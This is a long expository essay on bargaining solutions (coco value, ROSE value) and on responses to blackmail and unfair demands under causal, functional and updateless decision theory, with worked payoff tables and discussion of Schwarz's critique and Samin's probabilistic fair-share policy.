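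The same condition gives player 1 her 10. If she could only harm player 2, and he had a button that would give her 10 and him 0 instead, he would press it. If she then gains the option of leaving him alone, she must still get 10, because under the condition an extra option can never lower her payoff. Diffractor objects that being willing to concede to someone who can't avoid doing harm is no reason to concede to someone who could stop.

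### Fallbacks that the players would stick to

Diffractor's first proposal requires the disagreement point to be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal suggests an action to each player, and neither gains by ignoring the suggestion if the other follows it. A traffic light is the usual example of such a signal. The players then split the gain over the disagreement point equally, as before.

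This rules out player 1's threat, because she would prefer 5 to 3 if talks failed. The fallback and the agreement are both (5, 5). The hot-dog sellers still get $95 and $145, because each would go to the beach anyway. If negotiations break down, neither side faces a fallback that the other chose only to frighten them.

Many games have more than one correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, the fallback could be that A goes straight and B swerves, that they do the reverse, or that a coin toss decides between the two. Every outcome without a crash has the same total payoff, so there is no further gain to split, and the choice of fallback determines what each player gets. Diffractor knew of no principled way to make that choice. With more than two players, it is also unclear how much a group could secure for itself, because that depends on whether the other players form one rival group, split into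 several or fight among themselves. Diffractor asked readers to treat the problem as open.

A commenter on the post was uneasy about dismissing threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, since an updateless agent would carry out such a threat if it were part of the agent's best policy. The commenter also noticed that players could change their preferences before bargaining. This seems a serious problem when players can choose who bargains for them. If player 1 sends an agent who enjoys harming player 2, the harm becomes an equilibrium and the division goes back to (10, 0), at least if the rule counts player 1's own payoffs. The commenter didn't press the point hard, because the scheme probably gave players reasons to misreport their preferences anyway.

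### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It averages two imaginary versions of the game, one with each player holding the initiative. The player with the initiative commits to her strategy first, and the other makes his best reply unless she pays him to do something else. She has to pay him slightly more than his best reply would earn, so she chooses the strategy that leaves her with the most after paying him. He then offers a deal in which they do whatever produces the highest total, she gets the amount she could have extracted, and he keeps the rest.

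In the hot-dog example, with amounts rounded to the nearest dollar, seller 2 commits to the beach if he has the initiative. Seller 1 would make $50 there or $40 at the airport, so he pays her $10 to go to the airport. She ends up with $50 and he ends up with $190. If seller 1 has the initiative, she commits to the beach. Seller 2 would make $100 there or $80 at the airport, so she could pay him $20 to go to the airport and end up with $80. He offers her $40 to go to the airport instead, which also gives her $80 in total and leaves him with $160. On average, seller 1 gets $65 and seller 2 gets $175.

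The formula has the same form as Nash's, but with E₁ − E₂ in place of V, where Eᵢ is the most that player i could extract with the initiative. With a given strategy, player 1 can extract the highest total the two could then reach, minus the best payoff player 2 could then get by himself. A weapon that takes 1,000 from player 2 whatever he does lowers both the total and his best payoff by 1,000, so owning it gains her nothing. In the opening example, she can extract 10 − 5 = 5 by leaving him alone but only −4 − (−7) = 3 by harming him.

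Kalai and Kalai's paper also has a smaller game in which one player can sacrifice $1 to give the other $3. The three rules divide the gains as follows, with the player who can harm or sacrifice listed first:

| | Coco value | Correlated-equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat of harm** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Sacrifice** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Hot-dog sellers** | 95, 145 | 95, 145 | 65, 175 |

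As the middle row suggests, ROSE can give little to players who help others. No player ever gets more than their best possible payoff in the game without side payments, so a player who makes a sacrifice may only be compensated for what they lost. One reader pointed out that a baker with a finished loaf, who can only sell it or throw it away, would get one cent for it. To get more, the baker would have to make the deal before buying the flour.

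ROSE also gives up the condition about taking away actions, except for the player with the initiative. In Chicken, it gives both drivers 0 if they both have steering wheels, but if only one has a wheel, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. So although ROSE removes the incentive to build weapons, it creates one to throw away the steering wheel. This is a substantial drawback for agents choosing an algorithm before the game, because both drivers can throw away their wheels.

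### What remains unfinished

ROSE resists threats that do the same damage whatever the victim does, but not threats that depend on the victim's choice. Suppose player 2 can keep the (5, 5) division or give 4 to player 1, making it (9, 1). Player 1 finds a way to bring about (3, −7) if and only if he keeps his money. She can now get 9 if she has the initiative and still gets 5 if she doesn't, so the ROSE value moves from (5, 5) to (7, 3). She would gain no more if the harm were a hundred times worse. According to Diffractor, ROSE still rewards threats, but in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them rather than how much they would hurt the victim.

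If one player acts and the other can only pay, ROSE is provably the only solution that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Diffractor found a similar proof for two players who both act, but thought its conditions were not obvious enough.

The first extension to larger groups treated every game as a contest between two teams. It failed on an example in which a bomb in a house counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The method gave the bomb only slightly more than −1, so the bomb would do better by exploding. Diffractor fixed this by ranking all the players in a random order of initiative, which meant giving up the idea that any game reduces to one team against another.

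If players cannot pay each other, a ROSE solution may not always exist, and a simple bargaining problem can have several. Two players who favour different solutions must then bargain over which standard of fairness to use. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over these solutions, with a better fallback after each round, but had not proved that this works. No one had derived ROSE from more basic assumptions about how agents behave, either. Diffractor later added that an alternative to ROSE provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, though it too needed a lot of work.

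## Blackmail by a predictor

In Nash's game, player 2 could protect himself by committing to refuse before player 1 made her threat. Whether this policy is good against blackmailers in general depends on how well they predict their victims and how many of them make threats without predicting anything.

### When refusing is cheaper

Suppose a blackmailer demands 100 and will otherwise do 1,000 worth of harm. He threatens only the people he expects to pay, and he always carries out the threat if they don't. He predicts each person's response correctly with probability *a*.

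Someone who always pays receives a threat with probability *a* and loses an average of 100*a*. Someone who always refuses receives one only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, and loses an average of 1,000(1 − *a*). Refusing is better when *a* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

| Blackmailer's accuracy | Average loss from always paying | Average loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 200 |
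| 10/11 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 95% | 95 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

The blackmailer has his own reason to be selective. If carrying out the threat would also cost him 1,000, making it is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of payment is above 10/11. If it would cost him only 10, the chance need only be above 1/11.

In general, refusing a demand for *c* backed by a harm of *h* is the better policy when the blackmailer's accuracy *a* exceeds *h*/(*h* + *c*). This threshold falls as the demand grows. For example, if a blackmailer is right 95% of the time and threatens a harm of 1,000, someone who always refuses loses 50 on average. Someone who always pays loses an average of 95 if the demand is 100, but only 47.50 if it is 50, so refusing is better only against the larger demand.

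Other blackmailers threaten everyone, regardless of what they predict. Suppose they make up a share *r* of all blackmailers and the rest predict perfectly. Someone who pays is threatened by both kinds and loses 100 each time, while someone who refuses is threatened only by the indiscriminate ones and loses an average of 1,000*r* per blackmailer. Refusing is therefore better only if fewer than one blackmailer in ten is indiscriminate. If the selective ones are only 95% accurate, the limit falls to one in 21.

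### A program that nobody can stop

In real blackmail, the victim can hope that the blackmailer is bluffing. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out bluffing in a case they call mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that sends the victim a letter, then publishes the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she expects payment.

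A CDT agent who receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so CDT agents get letters. They would pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

An FDT agent compares the two possible outputs of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay", the letter comes and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and never runs the program. So she refuses, and would refuse even after receiving the letter.

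Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 a payer always loses. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. In the paper, the agent pays at an error rate of 0.011%, which looks like a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at the lower rate. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer is far more accurate than in the first example, because the harm is 1,000 times the demand instead of ten times.

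*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a version in which the opposite happens. A researcher threatens an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. He has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million, and he demands $100 million to deactivate it. The demand is so large that refusing is the better policy if his predictions are right more than 60% of the time.

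Their remedy is an updateless agent, which refuses even after the researcher has released the virus. It can imitate an agent that decides after seeing the threat whenever doing so is the better policy, but that agent can't imitate an updateless one.

Some letters that ask for money contain no threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million. He sends a letter explaining all this if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

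Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Here that act is paying, because an agent that gets the letter and pays can be sure there is no scandal. But paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. An agent that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million. A CDT agent correctly refuses. Refusing here prevents only the letter, whereas in mechanical blackmail it prevents the harm.

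### The baron and the countess

All of this assumes the blackmailer responds to the victim's policy. He could instead fix his own policy and leave the victim to respond to it.

Stuart Armstrong illustrated the point with a baron and a countess who have had an affair, in a story based on a model of Yudkowsky's. Exposure would cost each of them 100. The countess can pay the baron 10 or not, and the baron can adopt any of four policies:

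| Baron's policy | Countess's best reply | Payoffs (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Never reveal the affair | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Always reveal it | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Reveal it only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10, −10 |

If the countess takes the baron's policy as given, he chooses the policy of revealing her secret unless she pays, and she pays. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace if she refuses.

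But if the baron takes *her* policy as given, and it is never to pay, he loses 100 by revealing the affair and nothing by keeping quiet. Whoever moves logically first wins, and they can't both do that. The countess might get help from her brother, an archduke, who will shoot the baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. This works if the baron takes the archduke's policy as given.

One reader concluded that whoever commits first wins, since the countess's vow is worthless if the baron's is already in place. Nesov replied that nobody commits "first", because an agent's algorithm already determines how it would respond to blackmail, and announcing a commitment only informs other people of this. If the countess's algorithm would refuse, that was true before the baron made any plans. Others objected that people do change their minds, and the two sides more or less agreed that someone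 can run different algorithms at different times.

Nesov's reply makes it irrelevant who committed first, but the baron can use the same argument, because his algorithm was also there all along. Here are the payoffs for each side's two policies, with the blackmailer's first, given the original demand of 100, perfect prediction, and a harm that lowers both parties' payoffs by 1,000.

| | Victim pays | Victim refuses |
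|---|---|---|
| **Threaten only predicted payers** | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| **Threaten everyone** | 100, −100 | −1,000, −1,000 |

There are two equilibria in which neither side randomizes. In one, the blackmailer threatens everyone and the victim pays. In the other, the blackmailer is selective and the victim refuses. The payoffs in the table give some reason to expect the second, because threatening everyone never earns the blackmailer more than being selective unless it changes what victims do, and refusing is the best reply to a selective blackmailer. But this won't help a victim who meets a blackmailer that really is committed to threatening everyone.

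Perhaps the victim should refuse some blackmailers and pay others. A comment on *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* recommends refusing only if the blackmailer's choice really depended on the victim's. A victim who can tell the difference would refuse blackmailers who threaten only people they expect to pay, and would pay those who threaten everyone.

But this gives selective blackmailers a reason to become indiscriminate. Suppose that a share *u* of victims would refuse even an indiscriminate blackmailer. A blackmailer who threatens everyone earns an average of 100(1 − *u*) − 1,000*u* per victim, which is positive if *u* is below 1/11. A fairly small minority of stubborn victims can therefore protect the rest, although the stubborn ones suffer if an indiscriminate blackmailer threatens them anyway. If the blackmailer can recognise them and leave them alone, they protect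 only themselves.

Some blackmailers have good reasons not to sort their victims by whether they will give in. *Blackmail, continued* uses the example of American prosecutors who pile up charges so that defendants will accept a plea bargain. To keep the threat credible, they occasionally have to try someone who refuses and seek an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces that she will never accept a bargain gives them a reason to choose her.

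Suppose that 1,000 people would pay 100 each and ten would refuse. Threatening all 1,010 brings in 100,000, so it is worth doing unless punishing each refuser costs the blackmailer more than 10,000. The threats would stop if everyone refused, but ten refusers aren't enough to stop them. One commenter suggested that the refusers could identify themselves. Another replied that the blackmailer might still punish them, to keep everyone else from concluding that refusing works. The post concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

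### Telling a threat from a hard offer

Yudkowsky has long recommended that agents respond to offers but not to threats. To follow this rule, an agent has to be able to tell the two apart. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* distinguishes them using a default, which is roughly what happens if the other party does nothing. Blackmail leaves the victim with two options, both worse than the default, while a trade offers something better than the default.

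In the first example, the victim has 0 if the blackmailer leaves him alone, so paying (−100) and being harmed (−1,000) are both losses. Measured from the harm instead, paying is a gain of 900, and the blackmailer's demand looks like a generous offer to do nothing for only 100. Paying is 900 better than being harmed under either description, so these payoffs alone can't show which description is right. By the time the victim has to decide, being left alone without paying is also no longer an option. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be what people call a situation when their intuition tells them not to cooperate.

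Mistakes are costly in both directions. An agent that takes threats for offers will pay blackmailers, and one that takes offers for threats will refuse to spend 100 on a medicine worth 1,000 to it. (It could also refuse unfair prices only some of the time, just often enough to make them unprofitable.)

Doing nothing isn't always the right default. A passer-by who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond is only threatening to do nothing, but most people would call it extortion because he ought to save the child anyway. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union accuse each other of endangering the public, and they disagree about what the default is.

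A commenter on the post proposed distinguishing threats from services by how the other party would act if he thought his victim didn't respond to incentives. This test requires no view about what people ought to do. The passer-by is making a threat if he would then save the child for nothing, and selling a service if he would walk on. Mechanical blackmail is a threat by this test, since the blackmailer would never run the program against someone who ignored it.

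The same commenter objected that the test gives people a reason to become sadistic. If the baron enjoys ruining the countess, he would reveal the affair anyway, so he can sell her his silence. Diffractor's rule about fallbacks has the same weakness. The countess would have to ask whether the baron came to enjoy ruining her because he expected her to pay.

Another commenter pointed out that people want traders to pick them and blackmailers to pick someone else. Paying a trader encourages others to stock more of what the customer likes, while paying a blackmailer encourages others to look for the victim's secrets. Whether someone wants to be picked seems the most useful test for choosing a policy, because it directly considers what the policy will encourage. It also gives a sensible answer about the sadistic baron, since the countess doesn't want to attract more people like him.

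An agent that refuses to give in to threats can still do what the blackmailer wants when there are other good reasons to do it. A doctor in Finland, commenting on *Blackmail, continued*, described relatives who threaten complaints and bad press unless a fairly healthy grandparent goes straight to a nursing home. The doctor doesn't give in to such threats. But sometimes the relatives demand the right medical decision, and then making that decision looks like giving in.

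### Code that somebody has already copied

A CDT agent that sees blackmail coming will bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the blackmailer makes a prediction. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail shows how this can fail. The researcher with the $150 million virus now gets the agent's original source code. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance and takes it into account.

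A CDT agent reasons as follows.

1. The researcher will decide by working out what the original code would do.
2. Rewriting myself now can't change the original code or what he calculates from it.
3. If he concludes that I will pay, he will release the virus anyway, and I would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million.

So the agent does not change itself into one that refuses to pay. The researcher finds the same reasoning in his copy of the agent, concludes that the agent will pay, and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might even spend $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser.

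A chance to rewrite itself before the researcher obtains the code makes no difference to a CDT agent, because the researcher obtains the original version. It is too late from the moment the agent exists, just as it is when Newcomb's predictor relies on DNA from birth.

An updateless agent treats its copy's conclusion as dependent on its own. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a policy that provably leads to each. The best outcome here is no blackmail. The agent can prove that refusing leads to this outcome, because its copy would refuse too, so the agent refuses.

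A CDT agent that became a refuser by accident would not get the same benefit. The researcher would still see from the original code that the agent would pay, and would release the virus. The agent would then lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A policy of refusal protects an agent only if the prediction reflects it. In Retro Blackmail, the programmer is best placed to ensure this. If the programmer writes the policy into the original code, the researcher will read the code of a refuser, so even a programmer who follows CDT has a good reason to do it.

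### When the threat comes anyway

If blackmailers predict correctly 95% of the time, one in twenty people who would refuse to pay still receives a threat. Should that person still refuse and lose 1,000, when paying 100 would end the threat?

Philosophers came to this question through nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined someone who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, though retaliating would achieve nothing. He argued that forming the intention may be right even though carrying it out would be wrong. But a rational and good person can't intend to do what she knows would be wrong, so she may have a reason to corrupt herself.

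*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) poses the problem without bombs. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account by the morning. Kavka thought that you couldn't win the money just by deciding to drink, because you know you will have no reason to do so once the afternoon comes. Similarly, someone who knows that paying a blackmailer will be better once the threat arrives can't simply resolve to refuse, and needs something like the bet that Schelling's house buyer made.

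David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if adopting a policy is rational, given how likely it is to fail and how large the loss would be, then carrying it out after it fails is rational too. The refuser's average loss of 50 already includes the one time in twenty that she loses 1,000, a risk she accepted in order to lose nothing the other nineteen times.

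Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he asks whether someone who carries out a plan can still expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. She can if she promised to return a favour and has received it, but not if she made a threat and it failed, so she shouldn't carry out the threat. Soares and Fallenstein credit this article with the idea of choosing by policy, but under its test it seems a refuser should pay once a threat arrives. She loses 1,000 if she sticks to her policy, and would have lost only 100 if she had never adopted it.

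### Schwarz's dollar

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, has published his objections. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that academic decision theorists have said little about the theory in public, although Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

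In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone with a secret that would ruin him. A very reliable blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1, and nothing like this will ever happen to the victim again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. But as Schwarz puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because the victim has already received the demand.

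*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* defends refusing in a case where the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay only once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) times. Someone with a policy of paying is almost certain to lose $1, while someone with a policy of refusing has a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. These odds are an excellent reason to adopt the policy of refusing, but it is less clear that the policy helps someone who has already received the demand, since the unlikely mistake has already happened.

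Another defender of FDT, who goes by dxu, argues that the person being blackmailed may be only a hypothetical version of the victim in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably is if he refuses. Schwarz answers that this person is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

This defence works better if the blackmailer runs a simulation of the victim, but it still doesn't settle what a CDT agent should do. Suppose she faces the original demand for 100 and the simulation is perfect. If she expects to pay, she can think it equally likely that she is the original or the copy. Refusing would save the original victim 100 if she is the copy but cost 900 if she is the original, so she pays. If she expects to refuse, she knows that only the copy would see a threat, so she refuses. Either way, she does what she expected to do, so the outcome depends on which policy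 she starts with.

Schwarz accepts that selfish refusers may do better over a lifetime in a world like ours. But he distinguishes which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent from which act is rational for someone in a given situation. Payers always do better than refusers who face the same threat, though refusers may do better if one also counts how often each is threatened. Schwarz thinks comparing agents who face the same threat is the more adequate test of a decision theory, but admits he can't prove it.

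Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the second, at least in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma. But they have no exact definition of fairness, and Schwarz suspects the idea was tailored to suit FDT.

He also gives an example in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position would have none and be happier. As in the blackmail case, the FDT agent accepts a real loss to avoid something that can no longer happen.

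Schwarz's more technical complaint is that FDT has to evaluate outputs that the algorithm does not in fact give. This means supposing something mathematically impossible, and there is no accepted way to work out what would follow. Refusing also scores well because of scenarios in which no threat arrives, so nobody refuses anything. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that working out what follows from such suppositions is perhaps their theory's largest open problem. This problem doesn't affect the break-even values above, which assume that the blackmailer's accuracy is known.

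Schwarz argues that even the engineer doesn't need FDT, because she could build a CDT agent with enough pride to resist blackmail. If giving in to a blackmailer feels as bad to the agent as losing 950, it would rather suffer a harm of 1,000 than pay 100, so a good predictor won't blackmail it.

This is another example of strategic delegation. But the proud agent would still refuse to pay if the blackmailer were only 80% accurate, when always paying is the better policy. It would also pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, so it would remain a target for mechanical blackmail. An FDT agent would adjust its policy to the numbers in each case.

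### Refusing without deciding to

One can accept both that people should adopt a policy of refusal and that paying is the rational act, if adopting the policy means binding oneself. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that will execute a plan, and he has some sympathy for the view that an ideally rational agent would be able to do this. An agent that has bound itself no longer decides anything when the time comes, so its refusal to pay isn't an irrational choice.

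Derek Parfit gives a similar example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which he credits to Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best". An agent has to arrange them in time, and they may cost money. It doesn't need them if its ordinary reasoning already leads it to refuse blackmail. Such an agent would also avoid Kavka's difficulty, since it can intend to refuse if it expects to have a reason to.

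Schwarz warns that nobody can say in general which agents do well. This is a problem for the suggestion that everyone should bind themselves in advance to act like those agents, even in situations they don't expect to meet. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but someone committed to taking one box in the original problem gets $1,000, while someone disposed to take both gets $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched than Newcomb's predictor.

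A commenter replied that people judge each other's character all the time when deciding whom to trust, while demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. Schwarz thought such cases look less like Newcomb's problem once we remember that people also care about integrity, reputation and each other. For blackmail, the commenter seems to be right, because a blackmailer has an obvious motive to look for people who will pay, and it is hard to see why anyone would give those people millions.

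Someone who adopts a policy of refusal but agrees with Schwarz about the act has to make sure she can't act on that opinion later. Suppose she intends to refuse the demand for 100, but there is a one-in-ten chance that she will pay when the threat arrives. If the blackmailer knows this, and carrying out the threat costs him only 10, then threatening her earns him 1 on average and costs her 910.

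## Dividing a sum with an opponent who predicts your demand

Two people dividing a sum of money both gain by agreeing, whereas a blackmail victim would have been better off never meeting the blackmailer. But a demand for most of the money still works like a threat, because the person making it is prepared to leave both with nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein borrowed a small example of this from Slepnev (2011), and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* extends it. A and B each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. B can predict A's number perfectly. A can't simulate B, but knows that B's predictions are perfect.

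If A writes 5, B will foresee this and write 5, the most B can then get. If A writes 9, B will write 1. Writing 10 would be a mistake, since B would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. So A writes 9 and takes nine-tenths of the money.

B gets only $1 because it predicts A's demand so well. B can only adjust to A's number, so A moves logically first. This is another case of Dai's "stupid winner" problem. One commenter pointed out that the same thing happens without a predictor if A shows B the number and leaves the room.

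This can work even if B sometimes predicts wrongly. In the post's smaller version of the game, the players write numbers from 0 to 3. If A writes 1, A gets $1 whether B writes 1 or 2. If A writes 2, A gets $2 if B predicts it, and nothing if B expects a 1 and writes 2. Writing 2 earns A more on average if B is right more than half the time.

In the larger game, suppose B expects A to write either 5 or 9. Writing 5 earns A $5 whatever B expects, while writing 9 earns an average of 9*a* dollars if B predicts correctly with probability *a*. A should write 9 if *a* is above 5/9, or about 56%. This threshold is lower than the five in six required in the earlier game of Chicken, because a wrong prediction there meant a crash, while here A only loses the $5 it could have had.

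### A rock with $9 painted on it

A doesn't need to reason to get $9. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* replaces A with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. An LDT agent that simply best-responds will write 1, so the rock gets $9. Two copies of this agent playing each other can average at most $5 each, because neither has an advantage.

As with Yudkowsky's piece of cardboard, it matters where the rock came from. The post argues that an LDT agent who knows the rock's origin will give in to a natural rock, but will refuse someone who, expecting the agent to give in, turned into a rock or built a robot that always writes 9.

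The post then uses the rock to argue that no agent does best in every problem. Take any agent X.

- If X always writes 1 against the $9 rock, consider a game against X. The rock gets $9 in this game, but X can average at most $5 against itself.
- If X sometimes writes more than 1 against the $9 rock, consider a game against that rock. X averages less than $1, but a rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

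A commenter objected that a game against an LDT agent isn't "fair" in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the agent treats natural rocks and imitation rocks differently even though both write 9. The post's author replied that LDT can hardly be the best theory for fair problems if playing against someone who follows it isn't a fair problem. The objection affects only the first half of the argument, because the $9 rock treats every opponent the same way, which makes a game against it fair in that sense.

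Another commenter compared choosing a theory for one game to calling a lottery ticket a rational purchase because it won. This seems the better reply for anyone choosing an algorithm in advance, because they need to know how often they will meet natural rocks and how often people who would start demanding $9 if it worked.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

If B always writes 5, an opponent who foresees this will also write 5, but B will get nothing against a rock or anyone else who demands more. Yudkowsky found a way to discourage large demands without losing everything when somebody makes one. The idea comes from a work of fiction in which children learn to divide tokens. Mikhail Samin set it out in 2024 as a general answer to threats and commitments.

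Suppose one player, the demander, asks for *d* dollars out of $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. Let *f* be the amount the responder thinks is fair for the demander. The responder accepts any demand up to *f*, and accepts a higher demand with a probability slightly below *f*/*d*. A demander who asks for more than *f* therefore gets, on average, slightly less than *d* × *f*/*d*, which is *f*.

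If the fair share is $5, the results are:

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

For demands above $5, the chances in the table are upper limits, so the demander averages slightly less than $5. The responder should also reduce the chance a little more for larger demands, so that asking for $9 is worse than asking for $8.

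In the game with written numbers, B can follow the same rule when it predicts that A will write 9, by writing 1 slightly less than five times in nine. The rest of the time B writes 5, and neither gets anything. A rock that always plays 9 against B then averages just under $5, so it no longer does better than an agent that asks for a fair share. If A knows B's rule, A has nothing to gain by writing 9.

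The responder could also deter a demand for $9 by always refusing it, but both would get nothing if the demander made it anyway. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they would get a combined $5.56 on average. One reader of Samin's account suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that an offer of $4 out of $10 succeeds 40% of the time. This also makes an equal split the demander's best choice, but it wastes much more money. The limit of *f*/*d* is the highest acceptance probability at which the demander averages no more than *f*.

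The responder has to commit to the rule because, once somebody has demanded $9, accepting is worth $1 for certain and following the rule is worth only $0.56 on average. The benefit comes from deterring such demands. Suppose a share *s* of demanders will ask for $9 regardless of the responder's policy, while the rest know the policy and choose their best demand. A responder who always accepts will face only demands for $9 and get $1 each time. One who follows the rule averages 5(1 − *s*) + 0.56*s*, which is better if *s* is below 90%. A responder who always refuses demands above $5 does better than one who always accepts only if *s* is below 80%.

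Samin also applies the rule to Chicken. In his example, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 in a crash, and the fair average is 2. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the stubborn driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the fair average. A crash is so bad for the stubborn driver that a 3% chance of one makes stubbornness unprofitable. The rule is more wasteful when the demander has little to lose. In the $10 game, a demander who is refused loses only the money they hoped to gain, so the responder has to refuse a demand for $9 almost half the time.

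### When the demander thinks the demand is fair

Suppose the demander honestly believes that $6 is a fair share, perhaps because they did more of the work. The responder thinks $5 is fair and accepts with a probability just below 5/6. On average, the demander gets just under $5, the responder gets about $3.33, and about one-sixth of the money is lost. The responder doesn't have to work out whether the demander is greedy or sincere, and a small disagreement causes a small loss.

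Reasonable standards can differ by more than this. For the two hot-dog sellers, the coco value gives $145 to seller 2, and the ROSE value gives him $175. If they can't agree, both go to the beach, where he makes $100. The rule has to count only his gain over this fallback, which is $45 under the coco value and $75 under the ROSE value. If seller 1 uses the coco value and he demands $175, she should therefore accept with a probability just below 45/75, or 60%. On average, they then lose about 40% of the $90 that a deal would have added, which is about $36.

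People who bargain repeatedly could reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness. But if the responder raises *f* whenever demanders insist on more, demanders have a reason to insist. Samin would let people who share a culture converge on a common standard, but thinks an agent bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't adjust its standard, and certainly not towards an unequal one.

The rule also relies on refusal being final. Suppose the demander can ask for $9 and, if refused, ask for $5. They get $9 about five times in nine and $5 the other four, so they average about $7.22 and the responder about $2.78. Samin's answer is to refuse all early offers and leave only the last one to chance. This works if the responder can tell which offer is the last. But a buyer might improve an offer for a good reason, such as learning that the goods are worth more than they thought, and a responder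 who ignores all later offers will miss some good deals.

An earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's uses counteroffers instead of chance, as Anthony DiGiovanni explains in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Each side starts from the division it thinks is fair, then accepts less and less for itself, as long as the other side also gets a little less each time. For example, a bargainer who thinks 100 each is fair would next accept 98 if the other got 99, and then 96 if the other got 98.

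Suppose A thinks A should get $6, B thinks A should get $5, and both make concessions at this rate. They meet at $4 for A and $3 for B. A would have done better to accept B's standard immediately, so A gains nothing by exaggerating. But together they lose $3 for certain, compared with an average of $1.67 under the probabilistic rule. If each side gave up $11 for every $1 it took from the other, they would meet at $4.90 for A and $3.90 for B and lose only $1.20.

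DiGiovanni, who works on preventing conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that both sides would agree to exchange counteroffers. He imagines an AI called Clippy that expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down. If Clippy agrees to the exchange, Friendly will know that the two of them can avoid the worst outcome and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is hard to do.

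### A demander who guessed wrong

DiGiovanni has a similar objection to the probabilistic rule, which he calls the Fair Policy. He argues that it solves the bargaining problem only if either almost all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or the opponent chooses its own policy as a best response to the responder's.

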